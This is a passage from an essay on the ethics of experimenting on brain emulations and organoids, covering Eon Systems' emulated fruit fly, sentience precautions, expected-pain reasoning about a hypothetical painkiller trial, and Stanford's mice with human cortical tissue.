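Reduction should be easier with emulations than with live animals. The painkiller company could give each treated run the same random noise as one untreated run, so that the two runs differed only in the drug. If the pain scores within pairs have a correlation of r, the number of pairs the company needs is proportional to 1 − r. With a correlation of 0.8, it would need 100 pairs instead of 500, and the unrelieved pain would fall from 250 hours to 50. But brains are probably chaotic, so the drug might soon make the two runs diverge widely, which would weaken the correlation.

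For refinement, Sandberg proposes giving the emulation virtual painkillers or leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. He expects this to work far better than real painkillers, which wear off and have side effects. A laboratory studying how mice navigate a maze could probably switch off pain with very little effect on its results.

This remedy wouldn't work in a painkiller trial, because there must be some pain for the drug to relieve. The company could simulate only the nerves and spinal cord, leaving out the brain that would feel the injury. That would be a sensible first experiment because it would show whether the drug quiets the cells that carry the signal, but it wouldn't show whether the pain becomes bearable. People on morphine often report that they still feel the pain but it bothers them less, and much of that effect depends on the brain.

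Even in other experiments, switching off pain may not be enough. As Ars Technica points out, this would work only if pain were an animal's only source of suffering. An emulated mouse might also be frightened or bored, and according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, its virtual surroundings might have to be made more interesting. Pain also affects how a mouse sleeps, eats and moves, so an emulation without pain would be a worse model of a sick mouse.

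### Eon's fruit fly

The most advanced attempt to put an emulated animal in a virtual body is the fruit fly that the startup Eon Systems presented in March 2026. In a video, the fly follows taste cues towards what look like slices of banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, then walks on and starts to eat.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that nearly all the virtual fly's parts came from earlier work. The brain model, which Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and colleagues published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) reports that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same settings and scaled all the connections by a single number found by trial and error. Eon took its vision model from a second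 group and the body, which has 87 joints, from a third.

Eon's contribution was to connect the simulated brain and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in the fly's sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads some of its output neurons and moves the body, which changes what the fly senses next. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from its brain, but Eon reads only a handful, which it compares to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

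The fly's vision has almost no effect on what it does, and its body can't yet flee from an approaching object. The simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and changing internal states such as hunger. Eon itself warns against treating the fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce an animal's full behaviour.

Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross was less cautious. In remarks quoted by Futurism, he called the fly "a copy of a biological brain" and said that the question for the mouse was now "one of scale, not of kind". Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as Eon's fly, but scale isn't the only difference. As Mineault explains, wiring is very similar from fly to fly and determines much of what their brains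 do, while a mammal's cortex depends much more on learning, which Eon's model mostly lacks.

Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI* reports that Eon is also recording activity in living tissue. Sandberg had foreseen that developing simulations accurate enough for simulated animal tests would probably require tests on real animals. Researchers may therefore experiment on many mice before simulations spare any.

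In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of the roughly 166,000 neurons in a male fruit fly's nervous system, and hobbyists immediately began using it to play video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes a version that played the shooting game Doom. Whenever the fly took damage, the program punished it by stimulating two dopamine-releasing cells, which is quite close to pinching a simulated animal's tail. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) described "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about such demos, but thought the flies were unlikely to be sentient. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He found that most of the demos whose code he could inspect had no full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber was overtrained on a single track and made little use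 of what it saw.

### From fly to mouse to human

Under Sandberg's principle, Eon has very few obligations at present. The model leaves out so much that its activity can't closely match a real fly's, and Sandberg accepts this kind of mismatch as contrary evidence. Even if the activity did match, researchers would owe the emulation only what they owe a fly. As Ars Technica notes, even the strictest laboratory standards put few limits on what scientists do to invertebrates.

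Those standards may be too lax. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) found that adult flies met six of its eight criteria for assessing pain. The UK has recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient since 2021, and Weir's *What It's Like To Be A Worm* reports that this has led to a ban on boiling crabs and lobsters alive. If lawmakers gave insects such protection, the principle would extend it to an accurate emulation of a fly.

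With an emulated mouse, the principle starts to restrict what a laboratory can do. UK researchers would have to act as if experimenting on the emulation required a licence. They would have to limit its pain and show that the likely benefits were worth the harm. They might still get permission for a painkiller trial. Researchers already test painkillers on real mice by putting them on a hot plate, timing how long they take to lick a paw, and removing them after a set time.

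Applying animal welfare law to emulations would also carry over its inconsistencies. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most. The Act covers hamsters, so a laboratory that applied the same rules to emulations would protect an emulated hamster but not an emulated mouse. A better version of the principle would base protection on evidence about what each animal can feel.

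Emulating a human brings in a different kind of rule. A licence can permit researchers to hurt a mouse if the benefits are large enough, but not to burn a person who hasn't agreed. If researchers treat a human emulation as they would treat the original person, they have to obtain its consent, let it withdraw and keep the risk within the limits for human research. Sandberg, who accepts this, told Live Science that the suffering of a human emulation is as bad as that of a human, and that we should assume emulated people have feelings and deserve rights even if we doubt it.

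The painkiller company might answer that the principle refers to "the original system", and that a generic emulation has no original. But an emulated mouse would probably be generic too. Laboratories breed strains of almost genetically identical mice so that the mice are interchangeable, and the welfare rules protect each mouse regardless of which one it is. It would be strange if lacking a particular original made no difference for emulated mice but removed all protection from emulated humans. The original of a generic human emulation is an ordinary human brain, so the company owes the emulation what it would owe any human volunteer, including one it knew nothing about.

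Sandberg worried that laboratories required to keep damaged emulations running could end up with many patients who used a lot of computing power and had no realistic chance of a cure. At the lowest early estimate, keeping the trial's 1,000 emulations running would cost about $175 billion a year, so the company would probably have to pause them instead.

### A ban or proportionate precautions

Metzinger, the philosopher who worried that conscious machines would have nobody to speak for them, called in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He feared that people could copy such minds in enormous numbers before anyone knew how to recognise their suffering. In 2003 he had compared building the first conscious machines to engineering human infants with mental deficits in order to study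 them, arguing that the machines would also have deficits and would experience them.

His comparison fits the early stages of emulation best, when engineers are still correcting their mistakes on something that may already be conscious. It fits less well once an emulation works properly and lives in decent conditions.

A moratorium would also block one way of reducing the uncertainty. Sandberg doubts that we can work out by reasoning alone whether software suffers, and thinks we may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. We would probably learn less from this than he hopes, since an accurate emulation would say yes whether or not it felt anything. If we can't learn much by building one, the case for waiting is stronger.

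Bradley and Saad also favour waiting, but they set no date. They see a strong presumption against creating AI systems that merit moral consideration and then shaping them to human purposes. They would delay such systems until the ethical problems are solved, which they don't claim is impossible. They also see an advantage in debating the issue early, because useful human emulations aren't imminent and so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests.

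In the story about Emma, that advantage is gone by 2080. The company has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, most people expect human emulations to be very useful, and employees who raise ethical concerns tend to leave. If laboratories spend decades treating emulated animals as mere software, it will be easier to treat Emma that way too. Even someone who thinks an emulated mouse very probably feels nothing therefore has a good reason to adopt some rules while laboratories are still emulating mice.

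Others want milder measures than a ban. Chomanski cites the philosopher John Basl, who warned in 2013 that without oversight and training, researchers working on artificial consciousness were less likely to consider their subjects' welfare.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has developed the most detailed approach of this kind. He led the review of evidence behind the UK's decision on octopuses, crabs and lobsters. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to help people design precautions. He thinks panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, should then choose precautions in proportion to the risk. They would ask whether each precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, no more than is reasonably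 necessary, and consistent with what society does in similar cases. He also wants regulation to be ready before the first plausible candidate arrives.

Birch's approach is more flexible than Sandberg's, which treats an emulation the same whether its chance of sentience is 5% or 95%. Under Birch's, a citizens' panel could let hobbyists keep their emulated flies and still require substantial precautions from a laboratory with an emulated mouse.

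A panel would probably stop the painkiller trial, largely for consistency. According to Weir, about 400,000 people a year fall into a coma or another prolonged disorder of consciousness, and as many as a quarter of them may retain some awareness. Most people would be appalled if a surgeon skipped the anaesthetic because such a patient was probably unaware. A panel would find it hard to share that reaction and still let a company burn a human emulation with a similar chance of feeling it. Stopping the trial also wouldn't go further than necessary, because companies routinely test painkillers on people who have just had their wisdom teeth out, who are in pain anyway and can ask for a standard drug if the new one doesn't work.

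### Twenty-five expected hours

Talk of proportion invites arithmetic. If p is the chance that the emulation is sentient and h is the number of hours of unrelieved pain if it is, then

expected pain = p × h.

The untreated runs in the painkiller trial last 250 hours. With a 10% chance of sentience, the expected pain is 0.1 × 250 = 25 hours. If the drug is useless, the treated runs add another 25 hours, for a total of 50.

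The company could use this calculation to argue that stopping the trial is the greater danger. By the same estimate, there is a 90% chance that stopping it spares nobody, while real patients go on suffering. If the trial brought a good painkiller to 10,000 people one day sooner and saved each of them an hour of severe pain, it would prevent 10,000 hours of pain, against 25 expected hours from the trial. If the drug prevented strokes, some patients would die because of the delay.

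This objection is strong against very strict rules for emulated flies, or against a ban that kept laboratories using live mice. But it is a poor defence of the painkiller trial. If the emulation were certainly sentient, the trial would cause 250 hours of suffering, still far less than 10,000, and the same arithmetic would justify burning 500 unwilling human beings for half an hour each. Most people reject that because they think a person has a claim not to be used this way, even for a larger total benefit. They then have to decide how seriously to take a 10% chance of violating such a claim 500 times, and they can't settle that by calculating the expected hours of suffering.

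Bostrom's example of two pest exterminators suggests that researchers should take the possibility that an emulation suffers very seriously. The men have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one of them thinks he hears knocking inside. He isn't sure, so the other tells him to start fumigating. Releasing the gas would be reckless even if the chance of someone being inside were well below 10%. The exterminators could at least open the door and look. Nobody knows how to check whether an emulation is suffering, which makes going ahead harder to defend.

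The expected total of 25 hours also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. All 1,000 runs use the same kind of emulation on the same kind of computer, so either all the emulations can feel pain or none can, and the trial would cause either 250 hours of pain or none. A 10% chance that 500 people suffer for half an hour each has the same expected total as a certainty that 50 do, but someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters will think the 10% chance is worse. The 10% is a guess, and anything from 1% to 50% seems defensible, which puts the expected total between 2.5 and 125 hours.

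Expected hours are more useful for comparing designs. For example, running the first 25 minutes of the injury only once cuts the expected pain from 25 hours to about four, whatever one thinks of the trial as a whole. But hours don't measure how intense the pain is or how bad deletion is. Bradley and Saad add that an emulation with an unusual mind might undergo "alien harms", forms of suffering that humans can't experience or imagine. We can't include these harms in the calculation, and they might be worse than the burn.

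A company that relied on such calculations might give its emulations some pleasure to offset their suffering. Bradley and Saad doubt that it would pay for this, since most people buy the cheaper meat from animals that had worse lives. They also borrow Schwitzgebel's reply that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her in the nose. The pleasure would also have to go to the emulation that was hurt, because pleasure in one run doesn't compensate an emulation that suffered in another.

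## Brain organoids and mice with human brain tissue

Scientists already test drugs on brain organoids, which are small clusters of living human neurons and other cells that resemble one region of a developing brain. They grow organoids from stem cells, which they make by reprogramming a donor's skin cells. In September 2026 researchers at Stanford University reported that they had filled most of the space normally occupied by a mouse's cortex with this kind of human tissue. Their work is as close as existing research comes to the imagined painkiller trial, and in both cases nobody can say for certain what the subject feels.

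Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) describes a Johns Hopkins University laboratory with 500 to 600 organoids, which look like tufts of cotton and are about a millimetre across at a month old. Their neurons fire and form connections. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, says they still aren't brains because they have the wrong architecture, much as a broom closet isn't a skyscraper.

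To test a drug, researchers can grow organoids from a patient with a harmful mutation, find out what has gone wrong in the neurons, and see whether the drug corrects it. According to KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026), the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca, whose Stanford laboratory also made the mice, used organoids to develop a potential treatment for a rare cause of autism and epilepsy. The disorder, Timothy syndrome, keeps calcium channels in neurons open for too long. In 2024 Pașca's team reported that short strands of synthetic genetic material corrected this defect in organoids and in human tissue growing inside rats. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration said it would promote organoids as an alternative to animals in drug safety tests.

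An organoid has its donor's genes but none of her memories, because those depend on connections in her brain and the organoid grew from her skin. An organoid made from a woman with schizophrenia would carry her inherited risk of the illness but no memory of having it. In that sense it is as generic as an emulation that copies no particular person. Researchers who defend this work usually argue that organoids can't feel, rather than that they are generic. If organoids could feel pain, their lack of anyone's memories would hardly help to defend the work.

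### Greely's dilemma

Researchers need stand-ins for the human brain because they can't do most experiments on living people's brains. Greely pointed out that a stand-in becomes more useful, but also harder to justify using, the more closely it resembles a human brain. In a 2020 article quoted by Discover Magazine's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* (2023), he asked, if something looks and acts like a human brain, "at what point do we have to treat it like a human brain". It would be hard to tell when research had reached that point because an organoid, unlike an animal, has no body with which to show distress by crying out or pulling away.

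In 2025 Pașca's team linked four organoids to model the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain. When they added capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, activity spread along the chain. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, told KIOS that this sounds disturbing unless one knows that the network lacks the circuitry to feel pain. A painkiller company could use such a network, like a simulation of only the nerves and spinal cord, to test whether its drug blocks the signals, but not whether the drug makes anyone feel better.

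The dilemma is much milder for some drugs than for others, because a stand-in only has to resemble the brain in the ways that matter to the experiment. The Timothy syndrome research depended on calcium channels, which can fail and recover in tissue that feels nothing. In the painkiller trial, the company wants to measure suffering itself. Unless neuroscientists find a sign of relief that also appears in unfeeling tissue, the company can fully test the drug only on a subject that can suffer. Trials of antidepressants would have the same problem.

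### Proposals for tissue that might feel

In 2018 Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, wrote with Greely and 15 colleagues that there was only a remote chance that the organoids of the time could feel distress. The largest were about 4 millimetres wide and had 2 to 3 million cells, while an adult human brain has 86 billion neurons. But they wanted an ethical framework in place before the models improved.

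They suggested several protections. Researchers could tell donors more about their plans, and donors could refuse particular uses, such as transplants into animals. Someone outside the research team could represent the tissue's interests, as a court-appointed guardian does for a child in a custody dispute. If a subject might be conscious, researchers could keep it under anaesthetic. An animal that gained advanced mental abilities could go to a sanctuary after the study, as some laboratory chimpanzees do. The group offered these ideas for discussion. They didn't want to halt the research, because they thought abandoning it would itself seem unethical given how much suffering brain disorders cause.

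For an emulation, an independent advocate would take the place of the guardian, and storage after the experiment would take the place of the sanctuary. Anaesthetic would defeat the purpose of the painkiller trial.

The bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed more detailed rules in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (2019). They would let researchers treat organoids that can't be conscious like other human tissue. As a precaution, they would count an organoid as potentially conscious once its development matched that of a fetal brain at about 20 weeks. Researchers would then have to follow rules modelled on those for laboratory animals, with a cost-benefit assessment and a version of the three Rs, and could use these organoids only if material that can't feel wouldn't work. Koplin and Savulescu would add protections for organoids with more advanced mental abilities.

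The requirement to try unfeeling material first would leave the painkiller company with little reason to use an emulation. It could test whether its drug blocks pain signals in linked organoids grown from hundreds of different patients. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) notes that tests on patients' own cells might reveal why a treatment works for some people and not others. Running an emulation of one brain a thousand times couldn't reveal this. The company could then offer the drug to volunteers already in pain. Even if some questions could be answered only with an emulation, rules borrowed from animal research would be too weak for one with an adult human mind.

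Takuya Niikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, start from a precaution much like Sandberg's. If nobody is sure whether an organoid is conscious, and ignoring the possibility might harm it, researchers should proceed as if it is. They can then ask what kinds of experience it could have. Niikawa and colleagues think this is easier to answer than whether it is conscious, because neuroscientists already know something about which brain activity accompanies which experiences. An organoid that resembled only the visual cortex might see flickers of light, if it experienced anything at all, without finding them pleasant or unpleasant. An organoid with working circuits for pain would need much more protection. Their framework supports restricting how researchers create and use organoids.

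This approach is much less reassuring when applied to an emulation. If an accurate emulation of a whole human brain has any experiences, they are presumably the ones a human brain would have in the same state. The company can still doubt that the emulation feels anything, but if an untreated run does feel like something, it is very probably painful rather than as harmless as seeing a flicker of light.

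Researchers who want to stay just short of consciousness in organoids need some idea of where it begins. In 2023 McKeown discussed whether they should seek out consciousness in order to avoid it. The danger is that the search could create a conscious organoid, since the most direct way to find the threshold is to grow tissue past it. The researchers might not notice that they had done so. In 2019 a team in San Diego recorded activity in organoids about ten months old that resembled the brain waves of premature babies in some respects. But as Farahany and Greely had pointed out, signs of consciousness in an adult don't necessarily mean the same thing in an infant, an animal or an organoid.

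Researchers could avoid the search by always ending experiments early, but then they would learn nothing from older tissue. A search would be easier to defend if they first refined their tests on volunteers going under anaesthetic, who can later report what they experienced, and then applied the tests to organoids that laboratories were growing anyway. Stopping early is hardly possible with an emulation that starts with an adult's brain.

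### The mice with a mostly human cortex

Pașca's team had already transplanted human organoids into newborn rats in 2022. The tissue grew until it filled about a third of one hemisphere, according to MIT Technology Review's *Human brain cells transplanted into baby rats' brains grow and form connections* (2022). The researchers had engineered some of the human neurons to fire under blue light, and the rats learned to lick a spout for water when the light came on. So the human tissue could affect the rats' behavior. But human neurons develop about 20 times more slowly than rodent neurons, and the rats' own neurons formed most of the connections before the human ones could compete.

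For the new study, the team bred mice that develop only 2% of the normal cerebral cortex and lack most of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The researchers injected about four organoids into the empty space within a few days of each mouse's birth. Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'* reports that the tissue took hold about 90% of the time. International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue* reports that after about three months the human tissue made up more than 90% of the cortex by volume, and some of its fibres reached as far as the spinal cord in the neck.

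The human share of each mouse's brain was much larger by volume than by number of neurons. Human tissue made up about half of the brain's volume, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Un profesor român de la Stanford, în spatele unui experiment fără precedent*. WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that each mouse lacked about 14 million of its own neurons and gained about 4 million human ones. A normal mouse has about 70 million neurons, so only about one neuron in 15 was human. The human tissue also didn't form the orderly layers of a normal cortex.

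Even without a transplant, the mice could walk, see, hear and smell, though they had trouble with fine movements, memory and social behaviour. Accounts differ on how much the human tissue helped. Pașca told WYSO that many of the deficits were gone, while Știrile ProTV reports only slight improvements in walking and some mental tasks. The team saw no new abilities. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher at the Technical University of Munich, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the connections are necessary for the tissue to work as part of the mouse's brain but don't prove that it does. Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026) adds that the researchers can't yet say which actions depend on the human cells. So there is little evidence that these mice can think or feel anything other mice can't.

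The human tissue did make the mice easier to harm. When the team kept some of them in low oxygen for five hours, the human tissue was badly damaged and the mice could no longer walk steadily. Ordinary mice, and mice with neither a normal cortex nor a transplant, were largely unaffected. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) describes the mice as a way to study conditions such as cerebral palsy and test possible treatments. They are useful for this because the injury they suffer from lack of oxygen is closer to a human baby's, which is a modest example of Greely's dilemma in a living animal.

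#### What the ethical review covered

Pașca consulted ethicists at Stanford and an external committee with patient representation. The project had approval for animal and stem-cell research. Outside advice was valuable because Stanford holds patents on making cortical organoids and Pașca is a listed inventor. Farahany, who served on the committee unpaid, told WYSO that the team had been "incredibly thoughtful".

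The researchers ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, to stop before the cells could form a connection in the mouse's brain that specialists regard as a hallmark of consciousness. Like the 14-day rule for embryos, this limit lets an inspector check a date instead of judging what the tissue feels. But it may not be cautious enough for everyone. Press accounts compare the tissue's maturity to that of a fetal brain between mid-pregnancy and six months. By age alone, the tissue had therefore reached the point at which Koplin and Savulescu would start treating an organoid as potentially conscious, although its poor organisation is a reason to doubt that it was conscious.

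The limit also applies only to the human tissue, and the mouse itself may be sentient. Nobody knows how much a mouse can feel with almost no cortex, but assuming that it feels nothing would be reckless, because some children born with most of the cortex missing smile, cry and respond to their parents.

Farahany thinks the mice should probably receive greater ethical care than ordinary ones. A good reason for this is that the human tissue might change what the animal can feel or understand. The presence of human cells is a weaker reason, since a woman with a pig's heart valve is no less a person. Changes in what the animal can feel or understand are more likely in a bigger brain. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute told WYSO that the human neurons might form more meaningful circuits in pigs or monkeys, which live much longer. Pașca told Live Science that transplanting human organoids into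 monkeys would not be justified at this point.

### What the guidelines require

The ISSCR's guidelines don't require special review for organoids that stay in a dish. In 2021 the society saw no evidence that they could be conscious or feel pain, but it told researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids became more complex. Schäfer explains that for transplants into animals after birth, the guidelines require additional expert review and continued monitoring of the animals.

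No single UK body is responsible for this research. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health studies in England, says in *HRA welcomes publication on neural organoid research* (2026) that organoid research falls within its remit if it involves people or their tissue. A May 2026 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics made nine recommendations, the first being that the government should explore future laws on emerging biotechnologies. In October the council formed an alliance of regulators, funders and scientists to write practical guidance. According to the council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, the guidance will probably cover consent, animal welfare and what "sentience" means for an organoid.

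Donors may learn very little about this research. Farahany and Greely wrote in 2018 that researchers generally described their plans to donors only in broad terms. In November 2025, 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others met at Asilomar in California to discuss oversight. According to the Dana Foundation's report, they were still asking whether donors should know that their cells might become brain-like tissue that lives for years in a dish or inside an animal. Montojo (2026) raised the question again in *From Principles to Practice*, after Stanford announced its mice with human brain tissue.

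Some donors' cells may even end up in computers. Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* summarises a *Nature* article about machines that use organoids to process information. According to the article, people who gave cells for medical research probably didn't expect this use. It recommends that developers start new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree or, if that isn't possible, ask the original donors again. An ethics committee should decide only if neither can be done.

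The same order would suit a company that pools data to build an emulation. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that scientists have mapped in the greatest detail came from a woman having surgery for epilepsy. Probably no one asked her whether her neurons could help to build a mind. Her contribution to such a mind would be tiny, but builders would need many like it, and they could ask future donors before collecting the tissue.

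### How a whole emulation differs

Most reasons for thinking organoids feel nothing don't apply to a generic emulation. Organoids are too small, lack the brain's architecture, and receive little sensory input. H. Isaac Chen, a neurosurgeon who transplants organoids into rodents, told Live Science that a mouse's head can't hold anything on the scale of a human brain, with its many specialised regions working together. An emulation would have all of those regions, and the company would connect them to a simulated body. This difference strengthens an emulation's moral claims more than any other. Someone who is confident that organoids can't suffer because they are only fragments should be much less confident about an emulation.

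An emulation with an adult's mind could also say that it was in pain. This wouldn't prove that it felt anything, but it would make ignoring its possible pain harder to excuse. If the emulation is conscious, it has a moral claim that organoids lack, because it can understand the trial and refuse to take part.

Unlike an emulation, a brain organoid is alive. If consciousness depends on the chemistry of living neurons, as the biological theory holds, an organoid the size of a pea might have some faint experience while a complete emulation had none. Anil Seth's version of the theory makes experience in an organoid less likely, because it ties feeling to keeping a body alive, and an organoid in a dish has no body to regulate. A mouse with human brain tissue has both living neurons and a body. People who find these theories convincing have a reason to worry more about the mice than about the emulation,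 but the theories are too uncertain to justify harming the emulation.

Being able to pause and copy emulations has mixed effects. Researchers can freeze and thaw organoids, but they can't return one to an earlier state or duplicate it exactly, as the company can with an emulation. This may weaken the objection to ending a run, but it also leaves the company less excuse for deleting an emulation that it could have paused. Copying makes a mistake about sentience much more dangerous, because the company can start 500 painful runs with a single command, while the Johns Hopkins laboratory has to grow and feed each of its 500 organoids.

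An emulation has less legal protection than human tissue, though this doesn't affect whether it can suffer. A company that scanned a donor's brain would have to follow the rules on obtaining and handling human tissue, but those rules would barely restrict what the company did to the emulation it made from the data. A laboratory that follows ISSCR's guidelines has to get expert review before it adds 4 million human neurons to a mouse, and has to monitor the animal afterwards. The guidelines would not apply to a company running a program that models all 86 billion neurons in a human brain.
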